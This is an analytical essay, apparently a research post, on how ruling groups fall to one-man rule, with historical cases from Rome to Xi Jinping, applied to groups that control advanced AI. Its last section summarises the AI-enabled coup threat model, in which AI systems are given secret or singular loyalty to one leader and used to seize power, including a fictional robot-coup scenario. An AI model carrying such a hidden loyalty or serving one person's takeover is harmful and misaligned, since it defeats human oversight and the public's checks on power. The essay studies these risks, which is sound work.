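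The model also assumes that smaller groups divide a fixed prize among fewer people. Heitzig studies the opposite case, in which the total benefit is greatest when everyone is included, and members can sign binding agreements and make side payments of any size. Under those assumptions, an agreement that covers everyone never breaks up once reached, however patient the members are. A controlling group beyond the reach of the courts can't sign binding agreements, so it can't rely on this result. But the contrast suggests that a group will be safer if its members add to the project's total value than if they are mainly rivals for the same control.

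#### Can people see far enough ahead?

Three holds back only if he works out what Four will do next. In laboratory games with powers of 20, 35 and 45, where the farsighted choice is to keep all three members, the full group almost never made up more than half of the coalitions that formed. Only about half of the weakest players accepted a place in a pair, which suggests that many saw the danger. The full group became more common as people gained experience, and slightly more common when prizes were larger.

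The members of a controlling group will have much more at stake than laboratory subjects and more time to think. They are also likely to know one another's history, so someone who has betrayed one partner may find it hard to recruit another. But they won't get several practice rounds, so a member who learns that he was the next victim only when it happens to him will learn it too late to act on it.

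## How have ruling groups collapsed into one-man rule?

Svolik, cited by Gehlbach and colleagues, found that about two thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships broke the rules. That should worry anyone who expects a charter to settle who is in charge, but it doesn't measure how often ruling groups collapse into one-man rule. The figure includes coups that officers staged to stop a leader from taking sole power. It also misses leaders who gather power while in office, since it records a change only when they die or lose power.

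*Power Concentration* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) measures leaders' power year by year in 280 dictatorships, which makes it possible to see how often leaders come to dominate their colleagues. It uses eight questions about each year to measure personalism, the extent to which a dictator personally controls the key levers of power, above all the hiring and firing of senior officials and officers.

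- Security forces: does he personally control the security police? Has he set up an armed force loyal to himself? Does he promote officers for their loyalty or background? Does he jail or kill officers without a fair trial?
- Party and government: does he choose the party's executive committee? Does that committee merely approve his decisions? Does he control appointments to high office? Has he created a new ruling party?

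A statistical model turns the answers into a score between 0 and 1, accounting for how hard each step is to take and how much it reveals about a leader's power. Even a leader with a high score does not quite have one-man rule, because his colleagues might still remove him if they could unite.

### How often and how fast leaders gain power

About 41% of first leaders, those who rule immediately after a group takes power, increased their personal power during their first three years. Their average score rose by almost 0.15 in that time. When Geddes and colleagues compared each leader only with his own starting point, the rise was almost 0.09 for first leaders and less than 0.02 for their successors.

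They attribute the difference to inexperience. The first leader's colleagues know how to run an army or a rebellion, but most have never bargained inside a dictatorship, and they can be slow to see how a new decree or appointment strengthens him. Those who survive into a second leader's rule have usually learned to recognize such moves.

Early gains in power tend to last. Leaders who concentrated power in their first three years added more than 0.06 to their personalism scores between the fourth and tenth years, and those who failed early did not catch up. First leaders in the top third for early personalism stayed in office for an average of 14.7 years, against 7.8 for those in the bottom third. Concentrating power probably helped them stay in office, though leaders who were secure for other reasons would also have found it easier to concentrate power.

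The unity of the group made a large difference. Geddes and colleagues could not measure unity directly, so they looked for signs of it from before the seizure of power. They treated a party that had already fought elections or a revolution as a sign of unity. They classed an army as highly factionalised if it had stood by while a popular uprising overthrew the government, or if the coup leader was a major or below, since senior officers in a disciplined army would not obey someone of that rank.

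| What the first leader faced | Share who gained power within three years | Average rise in score after three years | Average rise after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing party | 32% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| No existing party | 47% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| A more united military | 38% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| A highly factionalised military | 54% | 0.14 | 0.23 |

A leader can bargain with each faction separately. If he expels one, the others are more likely to compete for its posts than to defend it. Even a faction that loses some of its share may stay loyal because being expelled would be worse.

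Islam Karimov established one-man rule in Uzbekistan. The regional clans that ran the republic made him its Communist leader because they distrusted one another and he led none of them. In 1991 he banned the party, which weakened the legislature, and then abolished the vice-presidency, the office of his most dangerous rival. The other clans did not object, since most of them still had their share of the cotton, oil or banking business. In 1998 he dismissed the most powerful clan leader, Jurabekov, but reinstated him within months, after an assassination attempt that people attributed to Jurabekov. The threat protected Jurabekov until 2004, when Karimov dismissed him for good, but it did not protect the clans that could not make a similar threat.

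#### What leaders do first

In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda used the same eight indicators to trace the order in which leaders take these steps. Of 466 dictators, 373 took at least one. In dealing with the armed forces, 139 began by promoting loyal officers, most of them in their first year. Only seven began with purges alone, and they lasted less than four years on average, compared with 16 years for the 29 who purged as a second step, typically about six years after the first.

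Leaders seem to do better when they fill posts before arresting anyone, but part of the gap between early and late purges is automatic, because a leader has to survive six years to carry out a purge in his seventh. Some of the first-year purges may also have been carried out by successors who inherited an army that already promoted people for loyalty.

The remaining 93 dictators took none of the eight steps. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev lasted 18 years without them and Sangoulé Lamizana of Burkina Faso lasted 14, but the other 91 averaged 2.7 years. Restraint may have left some of them vulnerable, and others probably lost power before they could take any of the steps.

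### Rome's two triumvirates

Around 60 BC, three Roman politicians agreed privately to help one another. Pompey had military fame and loyal veterans, Crassus had money, and Caesar, the junior partner, was about to become consul, one of two heads of government who served for a year. Caesar used his year in office to pass laws the others wanted. In return he got a five-year command in Gaul, which came with an army.

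Pompey's best chance to stop Caesar came in 55 BC, when Pompey and Crassus were consuls. They could have let Caesar's command in Gaul run out, but they extended it for another five years. Pompey gained much from the deal, including Spain and an army of his own, and his opponents in the Senate probably seemed a more immediate problem than an ally hundreds of miles away.

Crassus died in battle in 53 BC, leaving Caesar and Pompey with armies and no third partner whom either had to fear. In December 50 BC the Senate voted 370 to 22 that both should give up their commands. One of the consuls, an enemy of Caesar, ignored the vote and asked Pompey to defend the state. Neither man could safely disarm first, and by most accounts Caesar also expected his enemies to prosecute him once he left office. In January 49 BC he invaded Italy with soldiers who had followed him for years. He won the civil war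 and became dictator for life, but a group of senators murdered him in 44 BC.

The second triumvirate had a firmer legal basis than the first. In 43 BC a law gave Antony, Lepidus and Caesar's heir Octavian joint emergency powers for five years, and they divided the western provinces among themselves. They also published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and each man gave up people he might have protected. Octavian, for example, let Antony have Cicero killed. The three men colluded in these killings and cooperated better on them than on almost anything later.

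Octavian ended up with Italy, where both he and Antony needed to recruit, while Antony took the richer East. In 40 BC Antony landed in Italy with an army when Octavian was still fairly weak. But many soldiers on both sides had served Caesar and did not want to fight one another, so the two made a new treaty. Three years later Antony lent Octavian 120 warships in exchange for 20,000 soldiers, most of whom never came.

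Lepidus lost power in 36 BC. He had a large army in Sicily and tried to claim the island, but Octavian walked into his camp and won over the troops. Lepidus spent the rest of his life under guard. Antony was far away, recovering from a disastrous campaign against the Parthians. Octavian now controlled the whole West, and five years later he defeated Antony at sea.

In both triumvirates, the winner took power with an army that obeyed him personally. The law creating the second triumvirate gave Lepidus the same powers as his colleagues, but his soldiers still deserted him.

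### The French Consulate

In 1799 Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, one of the five directors who governed France, wanted to replace the constitution and needed a general to help him. His first choice had died in battle that summer, so he turned to Napoleon Bonaparte. Their coup in November put Sieyès, his ally Roger Ducos and Bonaparte in charge as provisional consuls. The three were formally equal and took turns presiding.

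Sieyès expected to design the permanent system, and his plan included a safeguard against one-man rule. A mostly ceremonial head of state would appoint two consuls, one for war and one for peace, and a senate could remove an over-ambitious head of state by making him a senator. But Sieyès had no finished text. Bonaparte ridiculed the plan, called the drafters to his rooms for a series of evening meetings, and pressed them until they produced a different plan.

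France's constitution of December 1799 kept three consuls but gave nearly all power to the first, Napoleon Bonaparte. He alone could appoint and dismiss ministers, ambassadors and officers. On most other matters, the other two consuls could only advise him. They signed a register to prove that they had been present and could record their objections, but they could not block his decision.

The other coup leaders could have resisted during the five weeks between the coup and the new constitution. Bonaparte had the army's support, but he had held office for only a few weeks and still needed respectable politicians to make the coup look legal. But the other leaders had just used soldiers to break up a legislature, and they feared that a quarrel would bring back either the royalists or the radicals. Sieyès accepted a seat in the Senate and a country estate.

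Even then, Bonaparte's hold on power was not quite secure. When he left to fight in Italy in 1800, politicians in Paris discussed who might replace him if he lost. He won at Marengo, and became consul for life in 1802 and emperor in 1804.

He used the drafting of the rules to gain power, backed by his military prestige. In an AI project, whoever has the final say over the wording of the specification could be in a similar position, especially if the other members are in a hurry and have no draft of their own.

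### Stalin and the party's appointments

When Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in April 1922, a seven-member Politburo decided major Soviet questions by vote. Lenin was its dominant member, but strokes soon removed him from daily work. Trotsky ran the army, Zinoviev led the Communist International and the party in Petrograd, Kamenev led the party in Moscow, and Stalin's job seemed administrative.

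Stalin's office kept the personnel files, prepared the Politburo's meetings and recommended people for posts across the country. Provincial secretaries who owed him their jobs strongly influenced who went to party congresses. The congresses elected the Central Committee, which elected the Politburo. Stalin could therefore gradually change the membership of the body that could dismiss him.

In the summer of 1923 Zinoviev, Bukharin and several other colleagues of Stalin met on holiday and discussed how to curb his secretariat. They settled for putting some of his rivals on the Orgburo, the committee that handled appointments. This check would have taken little effort, but the new members rarely or never attended. They found reading personnel lists dull and considered themselves leaders and theorists.

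The clearest chance to remove Stalin came in May 1924, four months after Lenin's death. Lenin had left a letter advising the party to replace Stalin as general secretary, and the Central Committee heard it read at a meeting. Stalin offered to resign, but Zinoviev and Kamenev argued for keeping him, and Trotsky said nothing. Zinoviev and Kamenev were working with Stalin against Trotsky, whom they considered much more dangerous.

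Once Trotsky had lost the war ministry in January 1925, his enemies no longer needed one another. Zinoviev and Kamenev turned against Stalin that year but lost by 559 votes to 65 at the December congress. They then joined Trotsky, but it was too late to stop Stalin. A ban on organised factions, which they had all supported in 1921, made it easy to punish them for working together. Bukharin helped Stalin defeat all three, and Stalin then turned on him.

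In July 1928 Bukharin secretly visited Kamenev and told him that Stalin would destroy them. Notes of the conversation leaked, and Stalin used them as evidence of disloyalty. Bukharin lost his Politburo seat in November 1929. Stalin later had Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin shot after show trials.

In the models of coalition formation, a weaker member refuses to help expel a colleague if he would be the next to go. Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin were all in roughly this position, yet they all helped. They knew a great deal about political history, so ignorance does little to explain their choice. They seem to have misjudged who was strongest. Trotsky's power was easy to see because he had led an army in a civil war, but nobody else had kept track of the thousands of appointments that gave Stalin his.

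### Xi Jinping and the end of collective leadership

Xi Jinping became head of China's Communist Party and of its military commission in November 2012. His predecessor, Hu Jintao, had led the party for two years before getting the military post. Xi had sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making body, since 2007. When he became its head, the party cut it from nine members to seven. Each member had his own policy area, and by convention the leader was first among equals.

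Xi relied mainly on the party's discipline inspectors, who could detain and investigate almost any official. Under his ally Wang Qishan, they punished more than a million people in five years. Many of the cases were probably sound, because corruption was widespread, but the campaign also broke up rival networks and opened posts for Xi's supporters. It reached Zhou Yongkang, a recently retired member of the Standing Committee, although an informal understanding had protected people of that rank from prosecution.

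Xi also moved decisions into committees he chaired, including new ones on national security and economic reform. This reduced the role of the premier, Li Keqiang, without removing him. In 2016 the party named Xi its "core", and in 2017 it wrote his doctrine into its constitution. The legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in March 2018, by 2,958 votes to 2 with three abstentions.

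That vote drew most of the foreign attention, but it came late and changed less than it seemed to, because the party and military posts matter more than the presidency and had no fixed term limit. In 2022 Xi took a third term as party leader and filled the Standing Committee with allies.

Xi Jinping's colleagues probably had their best chance to stop him before the 2017 party congress, when leaders from other networks still held important posts. They had reasons to wait. Many had wanted a stronger leader after the 2012 scandal over Bo Xilai, an ambitious regional party chief, and Xi's anti-corruption campaign was popular. Anyone who objected to the campaign risked an investigation into his family's wealth. Each case threatened only one network, so the others could hope that the inspectors would stop there.

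This account is less certain than the others, because the party does not publish its leaders' arguments. Outsiders can't tell whether the Standing Committee could still remove Xi, which is the test of one-man rule. Loyalty has not protected his appointees. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the military commission whose rise Xi had overseen. The party congress due in 2027 should show whether anyone can limit Xi's time in office.

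### The steps that recur

Several of the winners got their start because others thought they were useful or harmless. Octavian was a teenager when Caesar died, and Sieyès saw Napoleon as a soldier who would carry out his plan. Geddes and colleagues give the more recent example of Hastings Banda, a doctor who had lived outside Malawi for more than twenty years. Young nationalists there recruited him because they assumed he had no long-term ambitions, but he forced them into exile and ruled for three decades. Choosing a leader who has no following is a poor safeguard if the office lets him build one.

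After that, the winner usually fills posts with people who depend on him and removes his rivals one at a time with the help of those who remain. Changes to the formal rules often come near the end, as they did in China, and mostly confirm a shift that has already happened. The Consulate is the exception, because Bonaparte changed the rules first and then used them to make appointments. A group that watched only for changes to its charter would have noticed Bonaparte's takeover, but it would have noticed Stalin's and Xi's years late.

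The other members of the ruling group usually had a lawful way to stop the future ruler while it was still fairly easy. Pompey could have let Caesar's command expire, and the Central Committee could have accepted Stalin's resignation. They held back mainly because he seemed less dangerous than some other threat, such as Trotsky, hostile senators or a royalist revival.

### Why these cases may mislead

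People remember these four stories because they ended in Caesar, Augustus, Napoleon, Stalin and Xi. Historians have much less to write about when a group shares power for a few years and then breaks up quietly. In Ecuador, for example, a junta of three officers took over in 1976 and handed power to an elected president in 1979. Collapse is less certain than the famous cases alone might suggest. In the larger data, fewer than half of first leaders gained personal power in their first three years, and many of those gains stopped well short of one-man rule.

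The missed chances also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Many party secretaries control appointments and never become dictators like Stalin, and a committee that dismissed every efficient administrator would have trouble doing its work.

The larger dataset also has problems. Geddes and colleagues rely on historians' accounts, which are likely to be more detailed for notorious dictators, and they acknowledge that one fact can count towards several indicators. For instance, Saddam Hussein's appointment of relatives to senior military and security posts counts towards three of the eight. Leaders whose colleagues removed them within months had little time to raise their scores, so the data may also leave out many failed attempts at one-man rule.

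The 41% is not a forecast for an AI company either, because these groups had already taken control of a state and no court could restrain them. Their leaders also had a police force and a treasury from the first day, which a chief executive does not have unless the company's AI systems can provide something equivalent.

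## Which ruling groups lasted, and what held them together?

Even dictatorships without a legislature or a party often keep a ruling council or politburo (Boix and Svolik 2009). Having a council therefore explains little about whether power stays shared, since Stalin had one too. But some small groups kept any one member from taking over, a few for about a decade and Venice for five centuries. The most useful evidence comes from moments when a member tried to gain more power or when colleagues had to force a leader out.

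### Venice's short terms and drawn lots

A closed group of noble families governed Venice from 1297 until Napoleon ended the republic in 1797. Their adult men sat in the Great Council, which filled most offices and supplied the electors who chose the doge, the head of state. The doge served for life, but the nobles usually picked an old man. The University of Oxford's *The Proud Oxymorons of Venice's Parliamentary Culture* describes him as a representative head with influence over other nobles but little power of his own. He could not open letters from foreign governments without his councillors present.

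Most other officials served briefly. The six senior ministers who prepared the government's business held office for six months and then had to stay out for another six. They took office three at a time, so newcomers always worked beside people who knew the job.

The Council of Ten, which dealt with threats to the state, had stricter rules. According to History Walks Venice's *Consiglio dei Dieci*, the Great Council elected the Ten for one year, took no more than one from any family, and barred them from other offices. Members then had to sit out a year, later two, even if they had joined only the day before the council's renewal. The doge and his six councillors also attended, so neither the doge nor the Ten could easily meet without the other knowing.

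These rules were tested in 1355, when Doge Marino Faliero, seven months into his reign, plotted to overthrow the nobles and make himself prince. Some of the conspirators revealed the plot. The Ten added twenty nobles to help judge Faliero and had him beheaded within days. He had no troops of his own. Venice later hired foreign captains to command its armies on land, and in 1432 the Ten executed the most famous of them, Carmagnola, for treason.

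After an armed revolt in 1310, the Venetian nobles created the Ten as a temporary council, which became permanent and gradually took over much of foreign policy and finance. This contradicts a University of Padua lecture's claim that Venetians in a crisis never concentrated power in a few hands but widened participation instead, although Faliero's trial does fit that claim. In 1582 the Great Council refused to elect the extra nobles who sat with the Ten on important business, and without them the Ten had to give up much of the power they had taken. The Great Council could do this because its members inherited their seats, so neither the doge nor the Ten could pack it with friends.

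#### How the lottery worked

From 1268 the Venetians chose their doge in ten rounds. They drew 30 names from the Great Council and cut them to nine by lot. The nine elected 40 people, a draw cut the 40 to 12, and the process went on until 41 electors chose the doge with at least 25 votes. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, analyse the procedure as computer scientists looking for ways to choose a leader in a network. They find that it gave minorities some chance while favouring popular candidates, and that it offered some resistance to bribery, since a briber could not know whom to pay until the draw.

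*How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* models an assembly with two factions and argues that combining selection by lot with large required majorities may have helped to keep the republic stable. A small calculation shows why it might. If one faction has 70% of a large assembly, it would win every direct vote. But if nine members are drawn by lot and seven of them must agree, as in an early round of the Venetian process, the large faction gets the seven places it needs in about 46% of draws, and the small faction does in about 0.4%. In the other 53% or so, neither faction can act alone, so they have to bargain. Losing to a majority that usually has to bargain is less frightening, which gives the losers less reason to use force.

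We can't tell how much of Venice's stability came from the lottery, because the nobles also grew rich from the same trade and the lagoon protected them from invaders.

### Soviet leaders after Stalin

Stalin's heirs had all lived in fear of his next purge. When he died in March 1953, Lavrenty Beria took charge of a merged ministry of police and state security, which gave him the power to arrest the others. Nikita Khrushchev, a party secretary, sounded out his colleagues one by one about removing Beria. The plotters needed the army because Beria's own men guarded the Kremlin. In June, army officers arrested him at a meeting of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, and a secret court had him shot in December.

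In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium tried to remove Khrushchev, the party leader. He replied that only the Central Committee could do that, since it had elected him. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, sent military planes to bring its members to Moscow, and they backed Khrushchev. He won partly because the procedure was followed and partly because, like Stalin before him, he had helped many of those members get their posts while he was party secretary. Four months later he dismissed Zhukov, who had been strong enough to rescue him and could presumably also have removed him.

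The treatment of the losers was new. Vyacheslav Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, and Georgy Malenkov, the former premier, went to manage a power station in Kazakhstan. In October 1964, Leonid Brezhnev and other colleagues, backed by the head of the KGB, called Khrushchev back from holiday and told him to retire. He did not fight, and he lived on a state pension until his death. The Central Committee also resolved that one person should no longer lead both the party and the government.

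In the earlier example from Boix and Svolik's model, where a revolt needs more than a third of the allies, lowering the severity of the punishment from 2 to 0.5 halves the offer that a challenger has to beat, from 1 to 0.5. Sparing the losers of 1957 therefore made it easier for others to move against Khrushchev in 1964. It would have helped challengers just as much against a leader who had done nothing wrong, but a group that has lived through Stalin may reasonably accept that risk.

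### China between Mao and Xi

China's leaders had similar memories of Mao Zedong, who had purged many of them. After his death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping and other veterans warned against giving one person too much power. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive terms. By 2002 leaders also followed an informal rule that anyone aged 68 or over at a party congress left the Politburo Standing Committee. The party leadership passed from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao that year and from Hu to Xi Jinping in 2012, without either successor having to purge his predecessor.

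In theory, such a schedule should keep ambitious people loyal, since they can wait for promotion instead of plotting. Retirement ages help because they empty the top posts at known dates. Magaloni's *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* also finds that party dictatorships outlasted military ones between 1950 and 2000. But a party can also last a long time under one man, so this finding is better evidence of how long regimes last than of whether anyone restrained their leaders.

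China's norms were also weaker than they looked from outside. Deng never held the top party post, yet in 1987 the Standing Committee secretly agreed to refer major questions to him. He and other elders, several of them officially retired, forced out two party leaders in three years. One of those leaders, Zhao Ziyang, opposed using martial law against the protesters of 1989 and spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Deng also picked out Hu Jintao as a future leader about ten years before Hu took over, so the smooth handover of 2002 owed much to Deng's choice.

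The norms probably held because veterans with standing in the army could punish anyone who broke them. Most of those veterans were dead by the late 1990s. Leaders kept to the norms for about another fifteen years, perhaps out of habit and perhaps because Jiang's and Hu's networks balanced each other. By the time Xi set the norms aside, nobody had both the standing and the means to object.

### Two juntas

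Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* that General Augusto Pinochet did not rule Chile alone under the military government of 1973 to 1990, although it is usually remembered as a one-man dictatorship. His evidence is unusually good because a retired officer lent him the verbatim minutes of the junta's meetings. Barros later discovered that the library of Chile's congress held a copy, which other scholars have since been able to use.

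The junta consisted of the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police. The presidency was at first supposed to rotate. Barros traces the end of that plan to the rules of 1974 and 1975, which also required the junta to pass laws unanimously. Pinochet took the presidency, but each commander could veto legislation. When Pinochet later tried to combine executive and legislative power, the navy and air force commanders stopped him. Barros reads the constitution of 1980 as the compromise that ended this dispute.

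The veto protected a commander only while he kept his seat. In July 1978 Pinochet and the other two junta members dismissed the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, Pinochet's most persistent critic, and most of the air force's generals left with him. Three members had expelled a fourth, much as the models of coalition formation would predict. But the air force kept its seat, and Leigh's successor, Fernando Matthei, had the same veto.

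The constitution soon limited the junta as well. Barros shows that the junta could no longer amend it alone and that a constitutional court had to review the most important laws implementing it. In 1985 the court ruled that an independent electoral tribunal must be working in time for the plebiscite on a further term for the junta's candidate. Pinochet was the candidate, and he lost on 5 October 1988 by about 56% to 44%. Matthei told reporters on his way into the palace that the government had lost. By Matthei's account, Pinochet then asked the commanders for emergency powers and they refused.

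*Personalization and Institutional Constraints* (2001), an article by Barros that draws on the same records, concludes that collective rule can be as cohesive and stable as personal rule. The minutes record only what the commanders said in the room, so they would not show whether a commander had already given way in private. The other commanders could use their vetoes to stop Pinochet from gaining more power, but they could not easily take away what he had, including a secret police that answered to him.

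Argentina's commanders shared power more evenly and got much worse results. The army, navy and air force seized power in March 1976, put the junta above the president, and divided ministries and provinces roughly equally among the three services. No one came close to ruling alone. The country had four military presidents in seven years, one of whom, Roberto Viola, lasted about nine months. But ministers often answered first to their own service and only then to the president, and each service could obstruct the others. Inflation averaged more than 100% a year. In April 1982 the junta invaded the Falkland Islands with little coordination among the services, and it lost the war in ten weeks. The navy and air force then withdrew from the junta.

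Members of both juntas commanded their own troops, but the juntas shared power differently, and that difference seems to matter. Chile's commanders left the daily running of the state to one executive and kept their vetoes for laws and the constitution. Argentina's divided the administration among the services, so a quarrel between two of them could stop ordinary work. Two countries are too few to prove that this mattered, and Argentina's army had been more divided than Chile's for decades. Still, a group controlling advanced AI would probably do better to require broad consent for changes to the chain of command than for every instruction to an engineer.

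### Comrades from a civil war

Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that African regimes that came to power through rebellion seldom broke down and had fewer coups than other dictatorships on the continent between 1960 and 2017. This may seem surprising, since armed men put these governments in power. The data include 21 rebel regimes, such as the MPLA, which has governed Angola since 1975, and the RPF, which has governed Rwanda since 1994.

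Meng and Paine say that rebel regimes were four times more likely to survive in any given year. This presumably means that their yearly risk of collapse was about a quarter as high as other regimes'. If, for example, the risk were 2% a year for rebel regimes and 8% for others (invented figures), 67% of rebel regimes would last twenty years, compared with 19% of the others.

The explanation starts during the war. A rebel leader who wants to win long, hard battles has to let his best commanders make decisions. By the time they take the capital, he and his commanders have depended on one another for years, so they have good reason to believe each other's promises. The winners also replace the old army with their own, which removes the officers most likely to overthrow them. Meng and Paine test this by looking at who runs the defence ministry. A nervous dictator often leaves the post empty or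 takes it himself. Rebel regimes appointed a defence minister more often, and he was usually a senior figure from the rebellion.

Chad's ruling group lacked that shared history, and the holder of the same post overthrew the government. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, describes a 1979 deal that gave the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry to three warring parties. The defence minister used his troops to attack the government, and by 1982 he had won. A member's own force can protect a deal as well as break it, so arming the members keeps the peace only if the protective effect is larger. In Paine's model, a leader who foresees the danger may prefer to fight at once, while he is still stronger.

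Long acquaintance could therefore make it safer for leaders to share control of armed force, but movements that quarrelled during the war were less likely to win it, so the survivors may have been more united from the start. A country can also avoid coups under one-man rule. In Eritrea, where rebels won a thirty-year war in 1991, President Isaias Afwerki jailed eleven senior comrades in 2001 after they publicly asked for reforms, and he is still in power. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe's old comrades removed him, but only after he had ruled for 37 years.

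Founders of an AI company who have worked together for a decade may trust one another for similar reasons. That trust won't extend to the many officials who would join them in a hurry if the company merged with the government.

### Switzerland, where outsiders choose

A seven-member Federal Council has governed Switzerland since 1848. Parliament elects the members individually to four-year terms. Each heads a ministry, but the council makes its main decisions together, and members are expected to defend those decisions in public even if they voted against them. The presidency passes to a different member every year and carries little extra power.

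The council's strongest member in recent times was probably Christoph Blocher, who had made his party the largest in the country. In December 2007 parliament elected someone else to his seat, and he went back to party politics. He was only the fourth sitting member since 1848 to lose a seat this way.

The seven council members hardly have to police one another, because Parliament decides who sits on the council and voters can force a referendum on a new law by collecting 50,000 signatures in 100 days. The case therefore doesn't show that seven people can keep one another in check. It is mainly useful as evidence that rule by committee need not end in deadlock, since a modern state has worked well enough without a single leader for more than 170 years.

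### Which conditions were present?

Five conditions come up repeatedly in these cases: members have their own sources of force; the group, not its leader, controls succession; members meet regularly; losers can leave safely; and a public or a court outside the group has some power over it.

| Group | Members with their own force | Who controlled succession | Regular meetings | Safe exit for losers | Outside public or law |
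|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice | No | The Great Council, partly by lot | Yes | Yes, except for traitors | None outside the nobility |
| Soviet Union, 1953–64 | Some had allies in the army or police | Presidium and Central Committee | Yes | Mostly, after Beria | No |
| China, about 1978–2012 | Veterans with standing in the army | Deng and other elders, later the top leaders | Yes | Usually, but not for Zhao | No |
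| Switzerland | No | Parliament | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile's junta | Yes | The commanders, then voters | Yes | Mostly | Partly, from 1981 |
| Argentina's junta | Yes | The three services | Yes | Until the trials of 1985 | No |

Regular meetings are probably necessary to hold a ruling group together, but they are clearly not enough. All six groups met regularly, but so did Stalin's Politburo in the 1920s, while he was defeating his rivals. By the late 1930s it held only a handful of formal sessions a year, and he worked through small informal groups instead.

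Members were protected from each other when all of them commanded armed force, as in Chile and Argentina, or when none did, as in Venice and Switzerland. The danger arises when only one member has an army or police force that obeys him personally. Beria was in that position for a few months in 1953, and the other Soviet leaders ended it by killing him. If a controlling group can't arm all its members, it might therefore try to make sure that none is armed, although that gets harder if one member can give orders to the AI.

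Control over succession seems to depend on who appoints the people who choose the next leader. Venice's nobles inherited their seats and Swiss voters elect their parliament, so no doge or Swiss president could fill the body that elected him with dependants. Soviet leaders could fill the Central Committee with their own supporters, and in 1957 it was less independent of Khrushchev than it looked. Yet many of the people he had promoted voted him out in 1964, so a leader who packs a committee can still lose its support.

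Giving rulers a safe exit can deny justice to their victims. Chile's junta issued an amnesty in 1978 that covered most crimes its men had committed since the coup, and Pinochet stayed on as army commander until 1998. These protections probably made it easier for him to give up the presidency, but they also kept most of the people who had tortured and killed for the regime out of prison for many years. Argentina's last junta gave itself an amnesty in 1983, but the elected congress repealed it, and a court sentenced two of the original commanders to life imprisonment. Later juntas could see from these two cases that an amnesty might protect them for years or might soon be repealed.

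Six cases are too few to work out how much each of the five conditions contributed. The cases are also well known partly because the groups lasted or failed memorably.

### Stable and brutal

In most of these cases, avoiding one-man rule did little for people outside the ruling group. Argentina's official commission documented nearly 9,000 disappearances, and human rights organisations put the number at up to 30,000. Each of the three armed services, whose commanders shared power, ran its own detention centres and carried out its own kidnappings. In Chile the state killed or caused the disappearance of more than 3,000 people. The commanders who blocked Pinochet's bid for more power had signed the same decrees as he had, and Barros finds that before the new constitution no institution could constrain the junta when its members agreed. Barros also finds that the courts failed to protect individuals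 from the repression after the coup.

Soviet rule became much milder after 1953, and the government released a great many prisoners. But its leaders crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, and in 1962 soldiers shot striking workers in Novocherkassk. China's elders removed Zhao and sent the army into Beijing within the same few weeks.

Fear of outsiders can hold a ruling group together. *The Dictator’s Power‐Sharing Dilemma* (2020) argues that a strong threat from the masses can end the danger of sharing power with other elites, if those elites dread rule by the masses more than they dislike the ruler. Its examples are Malaysian business leaders who feared communism and white South Africans who feared majority rule. Such elites will not attempt a coup if they have a place in the government, since a split might let the majority take power. South Africa's National Party governed from 1948 to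 1994 and could still replace its own leader, as it did with P. W. Botha in 1989. Its members restrained one another well, but for most of that time the party denied the vote to the large majority of the population.

Switzerland treated people outside its ruling group better, although its leaders were also tempted to misuse their power. Federal police secretly kept about 900,000 files on people and organisations, which a parliamentary inquiry exposed in 1989. At the start of the Second World War, parliament gave the Federal Council the power to govern by emergency decree, and the council was slow to give it up after the war. Citizens collected signatures for a vote to restore the referendum. The council and parliament opposed the proposal, but voters, who still included only men, passed it in September 1949 with 50.7% of the vote.

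## Does advanced AI remove the checks that members have on one another?

Lepidus lost his place in the triumvirate when his soldiers defected to Octavian, and Beria lost power when army officers agreed to arrest him. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can change sides or refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. By advanced AI, the paper means systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can also control robots. No system can do all of that today, so the argument is a forecast. It rests on three risk factors.

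- Singular loyalty: a leader could replace human staff with AI systems that obey him alone. He has to persuade or pay people, and some of them will still refuse an order they think is wrong.
- Secret loyalty: if a government or army widely used a system with a hidden loyalty to one person, he could turn it against them.
- Exclusive access: a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves, and so plan, hack or build weapons far better than anyone who tried to stop them.

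Each of these risks makes the others more likely. In a fictional scenario from the report, Nathan Reeves runs a single American AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. The armed forces buy equipment designed by those systems. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

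Reeves runs his project alone. If he had been one of five members, the other four would have had their best chance to stop him while he still employed human researchers, because some of those researchers might have warned them.

### Can a leader do without people?

Automating a workforce doesn't by itself make it obedient to one person. *AI-Enabled Coups* accepts that there will be pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in the armed forces, but argues that leaders can use their existing authority to push for obedience to themselves, and that following the law is hard to specify. Suppose an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settles which comes first. If the head of state gives an order whose legality is disputed, the robots may well carry it out. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that current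 American law might allow the armed forces to program robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

A would-be dictator faces a more serious difficulty, which is that running a country takes more than an army. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so many parts of society stopped wanting to cooperate. To rule without that cooperation, a leader would also need machines to run the ports, power stations and hospitals. But a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when other forces didn't intervene, so a leader might be able to take over years before he could govern without people. Workers could still obstruct him during those years, but he might already have imprisoned his colleagues.

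### How much AI research does AI do?

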